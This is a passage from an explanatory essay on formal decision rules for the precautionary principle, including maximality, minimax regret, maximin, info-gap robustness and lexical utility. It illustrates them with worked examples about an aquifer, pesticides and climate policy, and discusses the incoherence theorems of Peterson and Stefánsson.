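Experts can sometimes give a range for a probability when they cannot defend a single figure. Suppose the regulator requires the substitute solvent, and the company can either buy it on the market, for a total of 10 if prices are low or 20 if they are high, or sign a fixed-price contract for 14. The aquifer gets the same protection either way. If *p* is the probability of high prices, buying on the market has an expected cost of 10 + 10*p*. If a market analyst puts *p* between 20 and 60 per cent, that expected cost is between 12 and 16, so the two options cannot be ranked. If better evidence narrows the range to between 20 and 35 per cent, the expected cost is at most 13.5, and buying on the market has the lower expected cost at every probability in the range.

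This is an instance of *maximality*, a test that eliminates an option only if a single rival has a better expected result at every permitted probability. Troffaes compares it with other tests, using a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. The last column below follows from the payoffs.

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
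| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Comparing whole ranges eliminates only bet 4, whose expected gain is always below the sure 2.35 from bet 5. Maximality also eliminates bet 6, because bet 1 has a higher expected gain at every permitted probability, even though their ranges almost coincide. A stricter test, *E-admissibility*, keeps only bets that are best at some permitted probability, so it also eliminates bet 5 and leaves bets 1, 2 and 3. A cautious gambler who looks only at the low end of each range would still choose bet 5.

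The tests that compare options across the whole set of probabilities often produce a shortlist instead of a single option. Troffaes notes that the shortlist gets smaller as knowledge improves, while worst-case rules usually select one option even in complete ignorance. When little is known, a shortlist reflects the state of knowledge more accurately, but the regulator still has to choose from it.

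The bounds also need evidence. An analyst may have decades of price data to support a probability range of 20 to 60 per cent for high chemical prices. Nobody has comparable data on whether solvent vapour can reach an aquifer, so a range of 28 to 70 per cent for that would be as hard to defend as a single number. Sets of probabilities are therefore more useful for the costs of precautions than for the harm they are meant to prevent.

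### Minimax regret

When no range of probabilities is defensible, a regulator can still compare options by how bad a mistake each could turn out to be. An option's *regret* in a given scenario is the difference between its result and the best result available in that scenario. Under *minimax regret*, the regulator chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regulator needs no probabilities to do this, but must measure every outcome on a common scale.

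To apply it to the aquifer, someone has to put a value on the harm from contamination. Suppose the regulator sets this at 500 and uses the midpoints of the cost ranges, 10 for the tanks and 15 for the substitute. The solvent may reach the aquifer only by the known leak route, it may do so by both the leak and vapour routes, or it may be harmless. The table shows the loss from each option, with the regret in brackets.

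| Option | Known route only | Both routes | Harmless solvent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined tanks | 10 (0) | 510 (495) | 10 (10) | 495 |
| Substitute solvent | 15 (5) | 15 (0) | 15 (15) | 15 |
| Do nothing | 500 (490) | 500 (485) | 0 (0) | 490 |

Minimax regret favours the substitute by a wide margin, and this result barely depends on the figure of 500. Suppose the loss from contamination is valued at *L*. For any *L* above 15, the largest regret is *L* − 5 for the tanks, *L* − 10 for doing nothing, and 15 for the substitute. The substitute is therefore the best choice whenever *L* exceeds 25. People who disagree about the value of a city's drinking water might still agree that it exceeds €25 million.

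This calculation goes beyond Steel's efficiency requirement, because it puts a price on the harm and compares options that do not meet the same target. It is more useful for defending the choice of target, here the decision to block every plausible route, than for ranking precautions once the target is set. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke, who advocated minimax regret, showed that it can support a precaution even when nobody is sure the precaution will work, as long as going without it could cause enough damage. They also favoured "dual purpose" policies, such as climate measures that reduce local pollution too, because these bring some benefit even if they fail at their main aim.

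Oddly, minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on what else is on the list. In the table, doing nothing ranks slightly ahead of the tanks, with a largest regret of 490 against 495. If the substitute were removed, the best available result when both routes are open would be a loss of 500. The largest regret would then fall to 10 for the tanks and stay at 490 for doing nothing. The tanks would rank far ahead, although nothing about them or the aquifer had changed. A company that preferred to do nothing could exploit this by listing an option that it expected to fall through later.

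The rule can also rank precautions purely by cost, without pricing the harm. In the choice between the contract and the market, the contract at 14 has a regret of 4 if prices turn out low, and buying on the market has a regret of 6 if they turn out high. The contract is therefore the better choice, as it would be at any price below 15. That threshold is the average of the low and high market prices, 10 and 20, because with two options and two scenarios minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely. A critic could fairly say that in such a simple case the rule still assumes probabilities implicitly.

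With more options and scenarios, minimizing maximum regret can lead to a very different choice from treating all scenarios as equally likely. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components. They found the best emissions policy for each model, tested every policy in every model, and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. That policy reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy with the best average result, when all models count as equally likely, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

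This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Ranking policies by average regret instead of maximum regret gave almost the same path until 2050, so the result does not depend only on the single worst case. But Rennels and colleagues had few alternative models of the cost of cutting emissions, and many more of the damage from warming. A fuller range of cost models might have revealed larger regrets from cutting too fast. Anyone using minimax regret to compare precautions should check for the same imbalance, because the method accounts only for the errors included in the analysis.

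### Maximin and the dying lake

The *maximin* rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires less information than minimax regret, because the user only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. In the aquifer example, both rules select the substitute, whose worst loss is 15, compared with 500 for doing nothing and 510 for the tanks.

They lead to different choices in an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997). A lake seems to be dying, and people can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. According to one scientific opinion, only the iron acetate will save the lake. A second opinion is that the lake will recover anyway, and a third is that it will die whatever anyone does. Iron acetate would also harm land animals that drink from the lake, though this is less serious than the lake's death. If the lake's death is scored as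 −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are as follows, with regrets in brackets.

| Option | Iron acetate saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the example but misprints the first entry as 5 instead of −5, since its regret figure of 7 is correct only for −5. The largest regret is 5 for adding iron acetate and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. The worst outcome is −17 with iron acetate and −12 without, so maximin favours doing nothing.

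Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes, so he considers maximin the better formal version of it. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people would miss. Steel cites this conflict as a reason not to identify the precautionary principle with either rule. His own account also suggests how to handle the lake example. If the death of a lake is the harm that triggers precaution, the harm to animals is too small to make the iron acetate fail the consistency test, so that harm counts as a cost. The efficiency requirement then calls for comparing iron acetate with other ways of saving the lake, which do not include doing nothing. The −17 in the table is mostly the death of the lake, which the iron acetate would have failed to prevent but would not have caused.

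Maximin can also lead people to pay a lot to avoid a slightly worse result. In the contract example, buying on the market costs at most 20, so a company using maximin would choose the contract even at 19.9. It would save 0.1 if prices turned out high and lose 9.9 if they turned out low. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) likewise describes maximin decisions in climate policy as often too conservative.

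Extreme scenarios strongly influence both maximin and minimax regret, so it matters which ones are included. Hansson argues that far-fetched possibilities must be excluded but that it is hard to find a principled cutoff. In Steel's account, the knowledge condition sets the cutoff for harms, for example by requiring a plausible mechanism. Regulators need a similar standard for costs. Otherwise, an opponent of a precaution could invent a scenario in which it costs a billion euros, and both rules would count heavily against it.

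### Robustness

A *robust* option performs acceptably across a wide range of scenarios, though it may not be the best in any of them. The philosopher Jan Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that robustness is essential to precaution and that attempts to turn the precautionary principle into a decision rule of its own have failed. He distinguishes epistemic robustness, where models with different structures support the same conclusion, from decision-theoretic robustness, where the preferred option remains best when the assumptions within a model change. To test a cost ranking for both, a regulator could check whether an engineer's estimate and an economist's model agree that the tanks are cheaper, and whether the tanks remain cheaper if wages or energy prices rise.

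Sprenger illustrates the second kind with the Sumatran rhino. In the 1980s, conservation scientists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. They estimated the probability of threats such as poaching and disease, and how well each option would do against each threat. In the simplified figures Sprenger reproduces, captive breeding has an expected score of about 0.16, compared with 0.09 for each of the others. The scientists recommended captive breeding and policymakers adopted it, with results Sprenger calls disastrous. Captive breeding was especially vulnerable to accidents within a small population.

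A later team reanalysed the decision using *info-gap* analysis. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option might fall short. The best option is the one that tolerates the largest error. Captive breeding ranked first only if the original estimates were nearly right. When the team allowed for larger errors, a new reserve looked better.

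Applying info-gap analysis to costs requires a limit that nobody wants to exceed. Suppose that if a precaution cost more than 18, the factory would have to close and patients would lose their drug, the same harm that rules out immediate closure. The substitute, estimated at 15, could cost 20 per cent more than estimated before reaching that limit, and the tanks, estimated at 10, could cost 80 per cent more. In this example the consistency requirement supplies the limit. The efficiency requirement does not supply one, so a regulator who simply picks a budget and calls the measures that stay within it "robust" has added something to Steel's account.

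Info-gap analysis starts its search for errors from the best estimate. Sprenger notes that there is little point in tolerating large errors around that estimate if it is grossly mistaken. This weakness matters most when scientific uncertainty is severe. Robustness also has no single definition. A plan might count as robust because it stays within a budget in most scenarios or because its largest regret is small, and these standards can favour different plans. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this ambiguity among the criticisms of robust decision making, the best-known method in this family.

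### Plans that tighten on a signal

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where prediction is unreliable. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assigning probabilities to those futures. They then look for the conditions under which a plan fails and revise the plan to deal with them.

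*Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), a RAND research brief, reports one such project with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. The agency planned to serve a fast-growing population by using 75 per cent more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The plan would work well if the climate stayed the same, but the agency had not considered how climate change might affect it.

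The researchers combined projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that winter rain and snow in the region could rise by about 10 per cent but would more likely fall, by up to 20 per cent. They tested the plan in 200 scenarios with declining rainfall. The scenarios also varied in how fast the agency carried out its projects, how much water seeped into the ground, and what imported water would cost. For each scenario, the researchers added the cost of supplying water until 2040 to the cost of any shortages, priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imported water. They counted a total above $3.75 billion as a failure. That threshold was within 20 per cent of what the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions proved correct.

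The original plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 scenarios. It was likely to be very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin. The team compared the original plan with four versions that added measures from the start and four adaptive versions. Under the adaptive plans, the agency would monitor its reserve, the gap between water supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, it would promote more efficient water use and capture more storm water. Adding only this trigger to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to 30. Taking all the measures at once eliminated almost all failures.

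The 30 failures do not mean a 15 per cent chance of failure, because the researchers deliberately left out wetter futures and did not claim that the remaining scenarios were equally likely. The scenario counts do show that a plan with a trigger can cope with most of the conditions in which a fixed plan fails. The adaptive plan was not clearly the cheaper one, because the agency expected local water and efficiency measures to cost less than imports. Acting early would therefore also save money, though it would use staff time and political goodwill that the model did not include.

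The project also needed a price for the harm. The agency could estimate the cost of a water shortage because it could buy more water in a drought, but there is no market for replacement aquifers. When a harm can't be priced this way, a regulator can still use the method by checking in which scenarios each plan meets the protection target before comparing costs.

An adaptive plan for the factory might start with the tanks and soil sensors, which together cost 11, and require the substitute only if the sensors detected vapour. The plan meets the target of blocking every plausible route only if the sensors give a warning before the solvent reaches the groundwater and the factory can switch in time. A sensor in the aquifer would detect the solvent only after the damage had begun, and that damage would last for decades. Any plan that begins with a weak measure against an irreversible harm likewise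 needs a warning that comes before the harm and leaves time to switch to a stronger measure.

Even with good sensors, starting small isn't always cheaper. The adaptive plan costs 11 if no vapour appears and 26 if it does, while going straight to the substitute costs 15 either way. The largest regret is 11 for the adaptive plan and 4 for the substitute, so minimax regret favours the substitute. It would favour the adaptive plan only if the first stage cost less than 7.5, half the cost of the substitute. A regulator with evidence that vapour was very unlikely might reasonably choose the adaptive plan anyway, but here the regulator lacks that evidence.

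Adaptive plans also need someone to act when the signal comes. Sprenger notes that policy decisions are hard to overturn, especially in international negotiations. He offers this as a reason to choose robust policies, but it also counts against a plan that relies on tightening the rules later. The agency's plan specified the trigger and the response in advance, which leaves less to renegotiate. A promise to "review the matter in five years" is much weaker, and a regulator should not count it as meeting the target.

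### When to stop comparing

Every method here gives better results with better information, so a regulator can always argue for another study. The European Environment Agency warns that even sophisticated knowledge leaves some ignorance and that "Surprise is inevitable." A regulator who waits until no uncertainty remains will therefore never act. Further study has a cost and causes delay, and the regulator should compare it with the other options.

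A study is useful only if it could change the choice. If the tanks are cheaper than the substitute in every scenario and the target is to block the known route, learning which scenario is correct would not change the decision. Where the choice could change, regret sets an upper limit on what a study can save. The contract at 14 has a largest regret of 4, so even a perfect forecast of chemical prices could not save the company more than 4. Such a study may be worth buying for 1 but not for 5.

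The delay often matters more than the fee because the Meta-Precautionary Principle bars continual delay. In the solvent case, the company can start buying the substitute on the market now and decide about the contract when the forecast arrives. This protects the aquifer in the meantime and leaves only the method of payment undecided. When one measure must wait for a study, the regulator can often put another qualifying measure in place first, ideally one that is cheap to undo.

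Sometimes no interim measure exists because every option requires a large, unrecoverable investment. The comparison then needs a deadline. One way to set it is to take the shortest plausible time before the harm becomes irreversible and subtract the time needed to carry out the slowest measure. If vapour could plausibly reach the aquifer in three years and changing the solvent takes two, the regulator has one year to decide. If the result is zero or less, the comparison should end at once. When the deadline arrives, the regulator adopts whichever qualifying measure ranks as less costly on the available evidence.

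The evidence may still not show which measure is less costly. If the probability of high prices could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, neither the contract nor the market is less costly across the whole range. The efficiency requirement then favours neither, so the regulator may choose either, but it must adopt one. It can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as which measure takes effect sooner, which is easier to reverse, or who has to pay. Energy planners similarly keep a group of good plans instead of a single winner. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026), for example, maps the pathways whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable, so planners can choose among them on other grounds. If no such consideration favours either measure, drawing lots is better than another year of exposure.

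Two measures that cannot be ranked may not be equal in cost. The contract at 14 cannot be ranked against buying on the market, which has an expected cost of 12 to 16, and a fall in the contract price to 13.5 would not change that. If the two were equal in cost, the discount would make the contract less costly. A regulator who keeps reopening the decision could raise a company's costs through steps that each look permissible. The company could give up the contract at 14 for the market, since neither is less costly, and later give up the market for a new contract at 15 for the same reason. It would then pay 1 more for the same solvent. After choosing between unranked measures, a regulator should therefore switch only to a measure that is less costly than the present one on the available evidence, including the cost of the switch.

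## When the cheaper precaution protects slightly less

In the pesticide case, the regulator preferred sealed greenhouses at $150 million to withdrawal at $400 million because both kept the pesticide away from wild pollinators. But pesticide can escape from a greenhouse through doors and vents, or when a storm breaks the glass. Suppose ecologists agree that the pollinators are slightly more likely to die out under the greenhouse rule than under withdrawal, though nobody can say by how much. The two measures may then not meet the same protection target.

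This problem will come up often, because two real measures almost never protect equally well. If the regulator insists on exact equality, the efficiency requirement will rarely apply, and the regulator will have to choose withdrawal whatever it costs. Ignoring small differences in protection would let the requirement apply more often, but those differences can add up to a large one.

### Catastrophe first, cost second

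The strict answer uses *lexical utility*, which ranks options first by how well they avoid catastrophe and considers cost only to break ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes a version that the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed in 2021 and that Steel and Bartha developed further in 2023.

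In this model each outcome has a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The second is an ordinary measure of costs and benefits. To evaluate a precaution, the regulator averages each number across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first average is therefore minus the probability of catastrophe. The regulator chooses the precaution with the higher first average and uses the second only to break a tie.

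Suppose the chance of losing the pollinators is 1.0 per cent under withdrawal and 1.1 per cent with greenhouses. Withdrawal then scores (−0.010, −400) and the greenhouses score (−0.011, −150), where the second number is the cost in millions of dollars. Withdrawal ranks higher because its first number is higher. It would still rank higher if the greenhouses were free, or if the probabilities were 1.0000 and 1.0001 per cent. The regulator only needs to judge which measure is riskier, without knowing the actual figures.

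Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad would be a simpler way to give it priority, but it would not distinguish large risks from small ones. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) describes a doctor with three medicines that all cure a deadly disease but have different chances of causing a fatal reaction: 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so all three medicines come out equally bad. With pairs of numbers, the doctor can choose the safest.

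The model departs from standard decision theory on one axiom, continuity. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. For the pesticide regulator, this implies that some chance of losing the pollinators is small enough to accept in return for $250 million. A regulator with lexical utilities rejects every such gamble. When no outcome is catastrophic, the first number is always 0 and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

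Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne report that Bartha and DesRoches started from Steel's account, found several problems in it, and regretted that it was not quantitative. In Bartha and DesRoches's model, Steel's harm condition becomes the line between 0 and −1. They need no separate precautionary principle, because precaution follows from maximising expected utility once catastrophes have their own number. They also argue that nobody has to know the probabilities precisely. In some of their examples, a nonzero probability of catastrophe is enough.

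Steel and Bartha extended the model to several catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the best policy under the model minimises their expected number. If they are "terminal", meaning that nothing afterwards makes any difference, the best policy minimises the probability that one occurs. These aims can require dividing the same budget differently. Suppose a government faces two independent threats, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening. It can split its money and cut both to 30 per cent, or spend it all on one threat and cut that to 5 per cent. Splitting the money gives a lower chance of at least one catastrophe (51 per cent rather than 52.5), but spending it all on one threat gives a lower expected number (0.55 rather than 0.6).

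| Budget | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Split between the threats | 0.60 | 51 per cent |
| All on one threat | 0.55 | 52.5 per cent |

Spending everything on one threat is better if the government could survive a catastrophe and face another, but splitting the money is better if it could not survive the first.

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit, however large, could outweigh even the slightest chance of a public health catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model on practical grounds. When the stakes are high, the probabilities and values may be too indeterminate to tell whether continuity holds, and a decision-maker who must act anyway can use the model as a simple rationale for precaution. Steel and Bartha add that the model may be a good enough approximation and give better results than one that needs precise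 probabilities. This defence is reasonable when one measure is clearly safer than another, but much weaker in the greenhouse case, where the regulator would spend $250 million on a difference that nobody can measure.

### A chain of small savings

Steel's 2015 wording does not require such strictness, since confining the pesticide to greenhouses and withdrawing it both count as significant restrictions. But the regulator still needs a limit on how much protection it can give up, and an obvious one is to ignore only differences in risk that are too small to matter.

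Suppose there are eleven measures against some catastrophe. The first costs $20 million and leaves a 1.0 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each of the others costs $1 million less than the one before it and is 0.1 percentage points riskier. When comparing two measures, the regulator chooses the cheaper one if their risks differ by less than 0.5 points, and the safer one otherwise.

| Measure | Cost (millions) | Chance of catastrophe | Difference from measure 1 | Which is preferred? |
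|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 1.0% | | |
| 2 | $19 | 1.1% | 0.1 points, ignored | Measure 2 |
| 5 | $16 | 1.4% | 0.4 points, ignored | Measure 5 |
| 6 | $15 | 1.5% | 0.5 points, counted | Measure 1 |
| 11 | $10 | 2.0% | 1.0 point, counted | Measure 1 |

The regulator prefers measure 2 to measure 1, measure 3 to measure 2, and so on through measure 11. But it also prefers measure 1 to measure 11, so its preferences form a cycle. Whichever measure it chooses, there is another on the list that it prefers.

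The circle can do damage even if nobody notices it. A regulator that reviewed its policy every year and moved to the next measure each time would double the risk in ten years to save $10 million, without ever deciding that the saving justified the added risk. If it then compared the first and last measures directly, it would pay the $10 million to go back.

### The premises behind the circle

The circle does not depend on these particular numbers. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a theorem stating that a precautionary rule of this general kind contradicts other plausible conditions on rational choice. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson's earlier paper, gives a stronger version with four premises.

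| Premise | What it requires | In the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Difference proviso | If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither chance is negligible, and one chance is sufficiently greater, the other option is better | Measure 1 is better than measure 11 |
| Weak Archimedes | A better chance of ordinary benefits can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe | Saving $1 million makes up for 0.1 points |
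| Possible increase | It is possible in principle to raise the chance of catastrophe enough to count as sufficient, unless it is already almost certain | Ten steps add a full point |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | Measure 11 is at least as good as measure 1 |

In the proof, Weak Archimedes allows a chain of small increases in risk, each in return for some benefit. By transitivity, the last option is at least as good as the first. But the small increases eventually add up to a sufficient one, and the difference proviso then makes the first option better than the last. These conclusions contradict each other, so no decision rule can satisfy all four premises.

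Steel had already objected to the assumption in Peterson's theorem that a change in the chance of catastrophe can *exactly* balance a change in the chance of ordinary benefits. Steel argued that someone who can only sort outcomes into classes such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic" could only pick an exact balance arbitrarily. Stefánsson's premise avoids this objection because it only requires the benefit to be *at least* enough to offset the added risk. A regulator may not know what saving would exactly offset a slightly greater risk and still be sure that some enormous saving would more than offset it.

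Boyer-Kassem rejects the trade-off. In his view, the point of calling an outcome catastrophic is that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it, so precaution unsurprisingly contradicts a premise that says they can. Stefánsson accepts that some defenders of precaution may take this position, but thinks it has a serious drawback. Most people, for example, support research on artificial intelligence even knowing that scholars have warned of catastrophic risks from it, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses. Steel has written that defenders of the precautionary principle often dismiss absolutist readings of it as "unfair distortions".

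Boyer-Kassem's other main objection matters more in practice. Peterson's formulation compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try one of two methods. The first has one fatal scenario, with a 10 per cent chance. The second has five, each with a 4 per cent chance. Peterson's formulation favours the second method because 4 is less than 10, although that method is twice as likely to kill the team. Stefánsson replies that scenarios with the same outcomes should count as one, and that the theorem needs only cases with a single possible catastrophe. This answers the objection to the theorem, but a regulator comparing real measures should still add up all the routes to a catastrophe before deciding that a difference is negligible.

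Steel told Stefánsson that he takes these results to show which principles of standard cost-benefit analysis and decision theory he must reject. This is a fair response, since a conflict among four premises does not show which one is false. His later work with Bartha suggests that he would reject Weak Archimedes, because its lexical model gives up that principle and keeps transitivity. But rejecting it brings back the strict answer, under which the regulator pays for withdrawal. Steel can't both keep his preferences from forming a circle and let the regulator ignore small differences whenever it compares two measures.

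### A fixed limit on risk

A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe and ignore differences below it. With a limit of 1.5 per cent, measures 1 to 6 are acceptable, and the regulator chooses measure 6 because it is the cheapest of them. This avoids a circle because the regulator compares every measure with the same limit.

Stefánsson proves that this rule conflicts with *sub-alternative dominance*, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in every part of a decision, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the whole year. The principle applies only when the parts don't interact. A person might reasonably want a few drinks on any given evening but not on every evening of the year, because the harm builds up.

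Suppose that two pesticides each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of wiping out the pollinators. Each is below the limit of 1.5 per cent, so the regulator approves each one for its benefits. Together they carry a chance of almost 2 per cent, even though the chemicals do not interact, so the regulator must prefer banning both to allowing both.

The proof uses a slightly weaker trade-off premise than before, because a fixed limit rules out trade-offs for any option already exactly at the limit. It also assumes that the chance of catastrophe can rise enough to cross the limit. In practice, a regulator could not safely judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it, but would have to consider together all the chemicals for which anyone might ever seek approval. Stefánsson considers this a serious problem. The rule that ignores small differences has the same problem, in addition to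 its circular preferences.

A defender of precaution can accept this result more easily than they can accept circular preferences. Stefánsson concedes that sub-alternative dominance may not be a requirement of coherence, and he later noted that many other decision rules run into similar trouble when trivial harms add up to a serious one. Letting the limit vary from case to case would avoid the conflict, but he doubts that such a rule could offer practical guidance. However, a regulator can set a limit for the total and track how much of it past approvals have used, without foreseeing every future application. This would favor early applicants, which may be unfair but is not incoherent.

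### When likelihoods or values cannot be compared

These results assume that someone can at least judge which of two measures is more likely to end in catastrophe, so they do not cover complete ignorance, as Stefánsson acknowledges. Boyer-Kassem argued that this leaves out the most important uses of the precautionary principle, and that Peterson also wrongly assumed that all outcomes can be compared in value. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, suggested extending the theorem to outcomes that cannot be compared. Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by his objections in a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, and doubted that such an extension was possible.

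Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, assumes only one thing about choice, that a decision-maker can pick one or more acceptable options from any list. The decision-maker need not be able to rank all the options from best to worst. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. Some events may also be impossible to compare in likelihood.

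One of Stewart's theorems concerns a strict rule under which the option more likely to end in catastrophe is unacceptable, and two options with equal chances of catastrophe are both acceptable. Suppose two plans each carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, but under one of them the catastrophe is more likely to be the worse of two kinds. Both plans are acceptable under the strict rule. Stewart also assumes that an option improves when a better outcome becomes more likely and a worse one less likely, so only the plan less likely to lead to the worse catastrophe is acceptable. Stewart admits that a defender of precaution might reasonably drop the rule's provision for equal chances, which would remove this contradiction.

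The other theorem applies directly to the cheaper precaution. It combines the difference proviso with the premise that the proviso has at least one exception, a pair of options where the sufficiently riskier one is still acceptable. These contradict each other immediately, so the theorem looks trivial. But it shows that a defender of precaution must go beyond refusing to compare lives with money and hold that no saving of any size could make a sufficiently riskier measure even acceptable.

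Stewart's own proposal reverses the order of the lexical model, weighing trade-offs first and using caution only to choose among the options that remain. The decision-maker keeps the E-admissible options, those that are best at some permitted probability, then chooses the one whose lowest expected result is highest. In the earlier coin example, three bets pass the first test and the second selects bet 3. A regulator could use this proposal only after putting the catastrophe and the costs on a common scale, a step the efficiency requirement does not need.

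### Sharp lines and vague ones

The lexical model avoids circular preferences, but it requires a line between catastrophes and all other outcomes. Stefánsson (2024) argues that wherever this line is drawn, either trivial differences have extreme consequences, choices become circular, or no choice is permissible.

Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. It counts a certain number of patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown the number would stay at least one below that threshold, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open justifies the risk. Then a health expert known for contrarian views predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold. Everyone thinks this expert is probably wrong, but that one extra patient introduces some chance of a catastrophe, so no economic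 gain can now justify staying open.

The government could make the line vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But then it can keep accepting one more patient for a large enough gain until the number is clearly catastrophic. It must then prefer the policy it started with, as in the chain of eleven measures. Perhaps partway through the series it is indeterminate which of two policies is better. In that case, the government can still complete the cycle if it may choose either policy, and it cannot act if it may choose neither.

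Human extinction may have no such borderline cases, since humanity either dies out or does not, but Stefánsson finds the same problem in the probabilities. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the world. They were almost certainly wrong, but nobody could be completely sure. Under the lexical rule, even a tiny increase in the chance of extinction would have ruled out the experiment, whatever its benefits. Ignoring probabilities below a tiny threshold only moves the problem to the threshold, because one more dissenting professor could push the estimate just over it.

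Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. Stefánsson had already objected that a 2022 version of this idea relies on a line precise enough to raise the same difficulty. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel might accept that tiny differences can be decisive, and Stefánsson suspects they would, at least for extinction. He also grants that the lexical model may give better results than its rivals in many real decisions, because his examples depend on unrealistically exact predictions.

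A sharp line is probably the least harmful of the three results. A government that limits arsenic in drinking water to 10 parts per billion needs a limit that people can apply. It can admit that another limit would have worked almost as well, and it doesn't have to believe that 10.1 is vastly worse than 10. Stefánsson's objection is strong against anyone who thinks the line marks a great difference in value, but much weaker against a regulator who uses it as an administrative tool. Such a regulator, however, has to draw the line before knowing which measures will fall on which side.

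### Keeping the comparison out of a circle

A regulator can avoid the circle by comparing all the measures at once instead of in pairs. In the chain of eleven, it could start from the safest measure, which carries a 1.0 per cent risk, and treat every measure less than 0.5 percentage points riskier as equally protective. Measures 1 to 5 qualify. The efficiency requirement then favours measure 5, which saves $4 million.

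This works only if the starting point stays fixed. If the regulator takes measure 5 as the new standard at its next review, it will accept any risk under 1.9 per cent and move to measure 9. Another review would take it to measure 11. The result also depends on which measures are on the list. If a company persuades the regulator to remove measure 1 as impractical, the safest remaining measure has a risk of 1.1 per cent, and the regulator will choose measure 6. The regulator should therefore fix the list first, then turn the allowance into a definite limit, here a chance of catastrophe of no more than 1.4 per cent, and make that limit part of the protection target. A cheaper measure that appears later can replace measure 5 only if it meets the original limit.

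When nobody can defend a figure such as 1.4 per cent, the limit has to refer to something inspectors can check. For the greenhouses, it might require mesh on every vent, double doors, and repairs to broken glass within a day. The regulator would then judge that greenhouses built and run this way come close enough to the protection withdrawal would give. Ecologists can dispute that judgment without agreeing on a probability.

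The regulator should also record what it treated as negligible, and why. It might write, "We accepted a slightly greater risk from broken glass to save $250 million," so that the next official knows this allowance has been used. Without that record, someone might later accept slightly thinner glass, and then slightly fewer inspections, each time comparing the new rule only with the one before it. The regulator can also use these records to track risks that add up across decisions. If it has made similar allowances for five other pesticides, it can compare the total with what it would have accepted for all six together.

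## How the result differs from cost-benefit analysis

Most governments have a standard method, *cost-benefit analysis*, for deciding how much protection is worth its price. An analyst estimates the good and bad effects of each option, weights them by their probabilities, converts them to money, and recommends the option with the largest expected net benefit. US agencies have used the method since the Reagan administration, according to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), so a regulator who follows Steel's efficiency requirement may have to explain why the result differs from that of a cost-benefit analysis.

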